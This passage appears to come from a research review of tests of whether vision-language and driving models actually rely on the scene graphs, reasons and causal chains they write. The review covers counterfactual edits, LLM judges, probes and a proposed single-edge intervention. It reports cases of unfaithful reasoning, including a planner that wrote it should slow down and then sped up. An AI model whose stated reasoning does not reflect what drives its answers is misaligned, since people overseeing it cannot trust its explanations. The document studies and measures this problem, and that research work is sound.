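Batra and colleagues measured how often the two did occur together. For 692 held-out questions, they compared the triples $T_{\text{pred}}$ in the model's graph with the triples $T_{\text{gt}}$ in the reference graph, and counted the graph as correct if

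$$\frac{|T_{\text{pred}} \cap T_{\text{gt}}|}{|T_{\text{pred}} \cup T_{\text{gt}}|} \ge 0.5$$

| Graph | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 221 | 11 | 95.3% |
| incorrect | 365 | 95 | 79.3% |

Of the 586 correct answers, 62% came after a graph that failed the test. Accuracy after a failed graph was also close to the 77.5% the model scored on the whole set before it learned to write graphs. Batra and colleagues describe the graph as useful but "non-load-bearing".

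This is good evidence that a correct graph was often unnecessary, but 79% overstates how often the model bypassed its graph. A graph can fail the test and still contain the triple that matters. If the reference for the desk question has only (red cup, left of, laptop), and the model writes that triple with two other true ones, the overlap is only one third. The 16-point gap is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the answers used the graphs, or that clear photographs made both the graph and the answer easier. (The paper's main results give this model 92.8% on the same held-out set, compared with 84.7% here, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

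### Can training tie the answer to the graph?

Training might make a model's answer depend on its graph even though the reward doesn't explicitly require it. If a correct graph makes the right answer easier to produce, a model that uses its graph will earn more reward than one that ignores it. SaGe provides some support for this, since training on reasoning with names, boxes and depths gave 83.2% on V\*, compared with 79.1% for training on the answers alone.

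One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how the nodes could help. Asked whether a jar is left or right of a pitcher, the model writes that the jar spans 564 to 671 on the horizontal axis and the pitcher 770 to 908, then concludes that the jar is on the left. A reader can check both the positions and the conclusion. But learning to write boxes may have improved the model's general perception, and that benefit could remain even if the model answered without writing any nodes. The ablations change what the model was trained on, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

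A more direct test would be to change the text after the model has written it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) gives rules for inserting one mistake about an attribute, a relation or a conclusion, so that the reasoning supports a wrong option. For the desk question, the edited text could say that the cup to the left of the laptop is blue. If the model still answered "red", its answer would not have depended on that statement.

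Other training methods reward a closer link between what the model writes and its answer. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) rewards a written description if the model can answer correctly from it without the image. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to their question-specific graphs. Under either reward, a model that also has the image can still ignore what it wrote.

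*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, though only with text. Its model writes a graph of calculations, and a program executes the graph to get the answer. Changing a number in the calculation can then change the answer, and anyone can verify this. In a second version, the model also gives its own answer. It earns 3 points if this answer matches the graph's result, even if both are wrong, and loses half a point if it doesn't. A similar reward for the desk question would penalise a model that answered "red" after writing a graph that led to "blue".

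Senatorov and colleagues report that models trained this way tend to derive their stated answers from the graph. Agreement between the graph and the answer wouldn't establish this, because a model could choose an answer first and then write a graph that produces it. Executing the graph avoids this problem, but the answer can then be only as good as the graph. Averaged over four small models, executed graphs scored 59% on one set of generated arithmetic problems, compared with 32% for ordinary reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, executed graphs scored 19% and ordinary reasoning scored 61%. Previous exposure to the MATH problems may explain some of that gap. Still, requiring the answer to come from the graph is likely to reduce accuracy wherever the graph can't express what the question needs. For example, a program limited to the desk graph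 couldn't determine whether the red cup was about to fall.

### A badge missing from the graph

In *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives image features, a question and a machine-generated scene graph. The model gives more weight to the graph's triples that CLIP scores as matching the image well, then writes an answer followed by a reason.

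In one example, the question is what a woman in a film scene does for a living. In the graph, a person has a tie, holds a book, is next to a chair and is in uniform, and the book is on the chair. The model answers that she is a police officer because she is wearing a badge on her uniform, but the graph contains no badge.

Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph and the model's understanding of the scene complement each other. The badge could have come from the image features, in which case the reason may be true and the graph is incomplete as an explanation. The model could also have inferred the badge from the word "uniform", because police officers often wear badges. Looking at the picture would show whether the badge is there, but not whether the model used it. To find out, someone could hide the badge in the image without changing the graph, then separately remove the uniform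 from the graph without changing the image.

The model writes "police officer" before it mentions the badge, so the sentence about the badge can't have caused the answer. The graph came before the answer and could have contributed to it. Across the dataset, adding the graph raised the answers and reasons from 51.7 to 57.7 on CIDEr, which measures how similar their wording is to human-written ones. That is evidence that the graph affected the text in general, but it doesn't show that the uniform triple led to this answer.

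### Answering from the graph before using the image

Free360, a method by Tran and colleagues, controls which source the model can use to answer questions about 360-degree photographs. A vision-language model first finds the objects relevant to the question, then describes a close-up of each one. To find the relation between two objects, the program rotates the view to centre the pair. It also records whether each object is in front of, behind, to the left of, to the right of, above or below the viewer.

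The model then receives the question, its options and the graph, but not the image. If the graph lacks the necessary information, the model must output "CANNOT ANSWER", and only then does it receive the image. A reader with this record can tell whether the model had the image when it answered. For the desk photograph, the model should be able to answer the colour question from the graph. For the question about whether the red cup is about to fall, it should output "CANNOT ANSWER" and receive the image, so the graph alone would not be a sufficient explanation of its answer.

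This supports the third premise more strongly than showing a graph beside an image does. When the model answers without the image, visual details missing from the graph can't affect that final step. The model could still guess from the question and options instead of reporting that the graph is inadequate.

The method raised the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38.1% to 45.3%, and its accuracy on questions about where objects are relative to the viewer from 30.4% to 53.3%. Without the relations between objects and viewing directions, overall accuracy was 42.8%, so some answers probably depended on those relations. But these scores combine answers from the graph with answers from the image, and don't show how accurate each kind was.

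The record also covers only the last step. In one example, the question is how two shops are positioned, and the correct option is across from each other. The graph already contains (Toys store, across from, Yorozuya store), so the final model only has to match this triple to an option. A model with the image and the question made the difficult judgement earlier, when it wrote the triple, and the graph does not include a reason for it.

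The fallback also applies only when information is missing, not when it is false. If the desk graph had the two cups' positions swapped, it would still seem complete, so the model would answer "blue" from the graph without checking the photograph, which could correct the mistake.

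## Tests of whether vision-language models use what they cite

Some researchers compare the reasons a vision-language model gives with a reference graph, which can show whether the reasons are true but not whether the model used them. Others test whether the model used them by changing the image and asking the question again, or by examining the model's internal states.

### Comparing stated reasons with a scene graph

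SpatialChain, the benchmark in which Sousa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare written reasoning with GQA's scene graphs, has 899 test questions. The researchers chose long questions that chain several relations. One asks about kittens to the right of some bread that is itself to the right of a knife. All but four have yes-or-no answers.

The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the scene graph and the model's response, but not the image. It scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 for what Sousa and colleagues call faithfulness. Its instructions reserve 0 for reasoning that invents or contradicts evidence, and describe 0.5 as "mostly grounded" with weak or missing support in some step. The researchers count a correct answer as a shortcut if its reasoning scores 0.5 or less.

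| Model | Accuracy | Shortcuts among correct answers | With a cut-off of 0.4 | With GPT-5.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 82.2% | 19.4% | 2.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 22.2% | 2.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 26.0% | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4% | 26.4% | 1.0% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.0% | 0.9% | 54.6% |
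| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 45.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 47.3% | 14.2% | 65.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 58.0% | 29.6% | 69.9% |

"Shortcut" is too strong a word for most of these cases. GLM-4.1-9B's rate falls from 45.3% to 0.3% when the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so the judge considered nearly all of its "shortcuts" mostly grounded. Only the two InternVL models often gave reasoning that the judge scored lower.

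The second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter but ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. But GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under the GPT judge, while the fine-tuned models had the lowest under Claude.

Six people also scored 198 of the responses, two people per response. The correlation between the judge's scores and one person's was 0.49, compared with 0.44 between two people's scores. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both correlations were modest. In 56 cases the judge gave a low score and the people gave a high one. The reasoning in these cases mentioned fewer spatial relations, but people who could see the photograph found it reasonable.

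The score measures groundedness, which doesn't show what the answer depended on. One low-scoring response to a question about a teddy bear repeated the question as a statement. That gives a reader nothing to check, but the model may still have located the bear before answering. The kitten question has the opposite problem, because the picture contains no kittens and a model can correctly answer "no" without considering the bread or the knife.

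Sousa and colleagues' results suggest that a model's reasons can become better grounded in the image while its answers become less so. They fine-tuned the two Qwen models on 28,350 examples of reasoning that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from scene graphs. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's shortcut rate from 26% to 19%. But its accuracy rose from 78% to 91% on questions whose answer is "yes" and fell from 80% to 67% on those whose answer is "no". The researchers treat a large gap between these two accuracies as a sign that a model relies on language patterns instead of the image. The training data may explain part of the bias toward "yes", since 58% of its answers were "yes".

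### Causal graphs and causal chains

A full scene graph doesn't indicate which facts matter to a question. In *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, Pratama, Han and Ding (2026) therefore made a small reference graph for each question in their benchmark, ViLCaR. For "Have these people just married?", the graph includes a wedding dress, a suit and a decorated cake, along with the assumption that such a cake indicates a wedding. A vision-language model drafted the graphs. Object detectors and CLIP then helped to remove anything that wasn't in the image, and a language model answering from the graph alone removed whatever it didn't need.

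The researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with and without such graphs in its prompt. The graphs raised its score for naming relevant facts from 0.458 to 0.488, and its score for connecting them coherently from 0.652 to 0.690. Its accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 76.8%, which is about six more correct answers on a test set of roughly 1,250 questions.

Pratama and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack structural guidance, not the ability to reason, but the evidence for this is weak. Both reasoning scores rise with resemblance to the reference graphs, so a model could improve them by imitating the graphs in its prompt. The score for naming facts is also lenient, because a triple counts if at least half of its elements match. For the desk question, (red cup, right of, laptop) would count because it matches two of the correct triple's three elements. People checked only 30 of the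 graphs.

Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, had models write the graph themselves, in the form of a causal chain. One question asks what would happen to the umbrellas on a beach if a strong wind blew from the mountains. A good chain would be "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". The models answered questions about 500 photographs in ordinary text, then answered them again after first writing a chain. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both from 0 to 10. If $T$ is the average score for the ordinary answers and $C$ the average for the chains, the abstraction gap is

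$$AG = \frac{T - C}{T}$$

On questions about the effects of an action, for example, CogVLM2 scored 8.26 for text and 0.54 for chains, a gap of 0.93.

Seven of eight open models from 2023 and 2024 had average gaps between 0.50 and 0.92. The eighth, LLaVA-NeXT, had a gap of 0.03. The abstract gives chain scores below 2.5 for these seven, but Qwen-VL-Chat scored 3.8 and 4.3 on the two types of question, and InternVL2 scored 3.9 on one of them. Newer models did better, with a gap of 0.31 for Qwen3-VL and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

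Much of the gap came from models that didn't produce a chain at all. CogVLM2 followed the required format in only 1.6% of the responses analysed and usually wrote ordinary text instead. LLaVA-RLHF left 76% of its responses blank. Hoang and Hasan interpret this as a lack of structural understanding. They found that replacing the arrows with commas didn't help the weakest models, but concede that difficulty with the format could still be part of the cause. Fine-tuning on 45,000 examples had mixed effects. On questions about alternative situations, it raised Qwen-VL-Chat's chain score from 4.3 to 6.5 but lowered MiniGPT-4's from 2.1 to 0.5.

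A high score on the chain test shows only that a model can write a good chain, though the researchers describe the test as a measure of faithfulness. In another of their tests, four of the models wrote the answer first and the chain second, and the gap shrank for all four, from 0.50 to 0.14 for Qwen-VL-Chat. A good chain may therefore summarize an answer that the model has already given.

### Editing the feature that an explanation cites

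Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, change the image instead of only reading the explanation. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A model answers a question about an image, then explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of these features.
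4. A program checks that the change is mainly in the right place.
5. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether both fit the edit.

In one example, a model bases its answer on a racket's strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings.

The answer and the explanation each receive a score of 1 or 0, and the consistency score is their product. An unchanged answer can still be correct. For example, if a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, the tyres and windscreen are enough evidence once the headlights are removed, so the model passes as long as it stops citing the headlights. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), which presented the original version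 of the test, defined faithfulness more strictly, requiring that changing a decisive feature change the output predictably.

The newer rule is fairer, but it makes a pass less informative. A model can pass by repeating its answer and leaving out the headlights, whether or not they affected its first answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

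The 2026 study used 300 image-question pairs, of which 160 were about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial relations in three dimensions.

| Model | Answer fits, one edit | Explanation fits, one edit | Overall consistency | Consistency, spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
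| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

All six models did worst on the spatial questions, which are the most like the edges of a scene graph. These scores are imprecise because there were only 60 such questions. For Gemini, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.55.

The automatic scoring agreed well with people. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88. But the score also depends on which language model picks out features and judges responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with Qwen3-235B in this role and 0.54 with GPT-5.2. In the 2025 study, it scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from its own family, and 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. These differences are as large as many of the differences between models in the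 table.

The edits are also less precise than the test ideally requires. An edit passes the automatic check if it changes more than 10% of the target area and less than 30% of the rest of the image, and the judge works from a description of the intended edit. An answer might change because of something in the background, or stay the same because the model misperceived the new image. The edits also differed between models, because each came from the model's own explanation, so the models' scores aren't strictly comparable.

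For the desk question, recolouring the red cup green would be a good test of whether the answer depended on the cup's colour, but it wouldn't show whether the answer came from the model's graph. The model would write a new graph from the edited image, and both the graph and the answer could change to "green" without either affecting the other.

### Driving models and added hazards

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied models that write their reasoning before driving. Their planner describes the scene, justifies its next move, names a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" and then outputs a path. They define strict faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites one of these written steps:

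$$P\big(a \mid I,\, s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\, do(s_k = s')\big) = \sum_{s_{k+1},\dots,s_K} P(s_{k+1},\dots,s_K \mid s')\;P(a \mid s_K)$$

Here $I$ is the camera image, $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the written steps and $a$ is the path. The left side is the probability of a path after someone replaces step $k$ with $s'$. The right side sums over the ways the planner could continue from $s'$. It contains neither the image nor the earlier steps, so the equation requires that neither influence the path after the replacement. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path should turn right, even if the road in the image goes straight.

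Foutter and colleagues considered such interventions generally impractical as a direct training objective, so they used consistency instead. They altered written scenes, justifications and manoeuvres mainly to produce examples of bad reasoning, much as SceneAlign does. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on these and other examples to recognise when two steps are inconsistent, then used its outputs as a reward for the planner.

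On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, every link that the researchers checked was consistent in 61% of the planner's responses, compared with 43% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. The first planner's path error was about 4% larger. However, the researchers point out that consistent reasoning can still be a rationalisation.

They also tested whether the planner responds to hazards. An image editor added dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 scenes, and Gemini judged the responses:

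| Planner | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, an existing model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers describe the result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the increase is only from about three scenes to five. The result is also weak evidence that the reasoning guided the path. If the reasoning and the path had responded independently at the rates in the first row, both would have responded in about four of the 66 scenes.

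Even a much higher joint rate would not show that the planner uses what it cites, because the image affects both the text and the path. A planner that mentions a cyclist and brakes may have braked because of the image alone. In one example, the planner trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but then sped up.

### Reading edges from a model's hidden states

A model's written reasons may also differ from the information it contains. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested this with simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. They first asked Qwen3-VL-8B about the diagrams. These are some of the results:

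| Question | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the edge between A and B? | 12.5% | 80.6% |
| Is there an edge between A and B? | 50% | 81.2% |
| How many edges are there? | 20% | 83.8% |
| How many arrows point to A? | 20% | 53.7% |
| Which way does the edge between A and B point? | 50% | 53.9% |
| Is there a path through several edges? | 50% | 55.9% |

The model could usually report that an edge existed, but it did little better than guessing when asked about its direction.

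Yoshida and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from one of the model's hidden states. A hidden state $h$ is the vector for one position in one layer, and the probe's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{arg\,max}\,(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are trained. If the probe works on new diagrams, the hidden state contains information about the property in a form that is easy to extract. In early tests, some probes cheated by using whatever colours were nearby without identifying the right node. The researchers prevented this by adding diagrams in which the node or edge was missing, so that the probe also had to detect its absence.

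The colour and shape of a node were readable in the part of the model that processes the image, mostly near the node itself. Counts were readable almost everywhere, including in the background. Properties of edges were hard to read from any single position in the image, but usually became much easier to read at the words in the question that named the two nodes. The direction of an edge also became much easier to read there, although the model could hardly report it. Information about longer paths was only weakly readable.

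The researchers tested whether the model used this information by corrupting the hidden states from which the probes had worked best. They report that the information contributed to the model's answers for some properties. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, but corrupting a hidden state can also remove other information needed for the answer.

Another problem with some of the probe results for images is that the researchers report each layer's accuracy at its best position, which they chose using the test diagrams themselves. With many positions to choose from, the best one will tend to beat chance slightly even if none contains useful information. This matters most for scores just above chance, but it doesn't explain the sharp rise at the words that name the nodes.

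The study used diagrams, and the main findings also held for flowcharts, but models may process "left of" differently in photographs. Still, the results show why finding an edge inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it. A probe might detect that the red cup is to the left of the laptop, and the displayed graph might contain the same edge, even though the answer "red" depended on neither.

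### Altering one edge of a written graph

A more direct test would alter one edge of a model's graph, keep the image the same and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model is asked the color of the cup to the left of the laptop. It lists a red cup, a blue cup and a laptop, writes the edge (red cup, left of, laptop), and answers "red". The tester reruns the model, stops it after the graph, changes the edge to (blue cup, left of, laptop), and lets the model continue. If it now answers "blue", the answer depended on that edge. If it still answers "red", the image or something else was enough to produce that answer.

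The model must also rewrite any reasoning between the graph and the answer, since the old reasoning would still support "red". Text before the graph can cause the same problem. SpatialThinker, for example, describes the image before writing its graph, so the tester would have to remove or alter any mention of the red cup's position in that description.

Some comparisons are needed to interpret the result:

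| Graph | Photograph | Answer from the graph | Answer from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| as written | original | red | red |
| (blue cup, left of, laptop) | original | blue | red |
| an unrelated edge altered | original | red | red |
| (laptop, right of, red cup) | original | red | red |
| (blue cup, left of, laptop) | blank | blue | none |

Altering an unrelated edge would show how often any change to the text changes the answer. The reversed wording tests the fourth premise, because a model that interprets "left of" as a reader does should give the same answer with both versions. The blank photograph shows whether the model can answer from the graph alone.

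If $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $G$ the original graph, $G'$ the altered graph and $y'$ the answer that $G'$ supports, the effect of the edge is

$$D = P(y' \mid I, q, G') - P(y' \mid I, q, G)$$

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 120 answers match the altered graph after the change, compared with four before it. Then $D = 0.60 - 0.02 = 0.58$. The margin of error on the 60% would be about 7 percentage points, or about 12 with 66 questions, the number of scenes in the hazard test.

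A model that still answers "red" after the change hasn't necessarily ignored its graph, because the photograph and the graph may each have been enough for the answer. A reverse test can check for this by keeping the graph and using a photograph in which the cups have swapped places. (Ding and colleagues mention a similar method, VisualSwap, which replaces the image after a model has written a self-reflective statement.) If the answer stays the same after either change alone but not after both together, either source was enough.

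An answer of "blue" would support the second premise, that the answer depended on the part shown. Checking the third premise would require further tests, such as changing the blue cup to white in both the photograph and the list of objects while keeping the original edge.

None of the studies described in this section applies the single-edge test to a written scene graph, but some come close. Pandey and colleagues swapped whole graphs instead of single edges, and *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* inserts single mistakes into written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues included a comparison planner that learned from a reward based on counterfactual changes to its reasoning. Its reasoning was about as consistent (43.9%) as that of the planner trained only for accurate paths (43.4%).

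GQA would be convenient for this test because each question has a functional program. Running the desk question's program on the altered graph returns "blue", so a computer could generate the expected answers. The basic test would then need neither an image editor nor a language model as judge.
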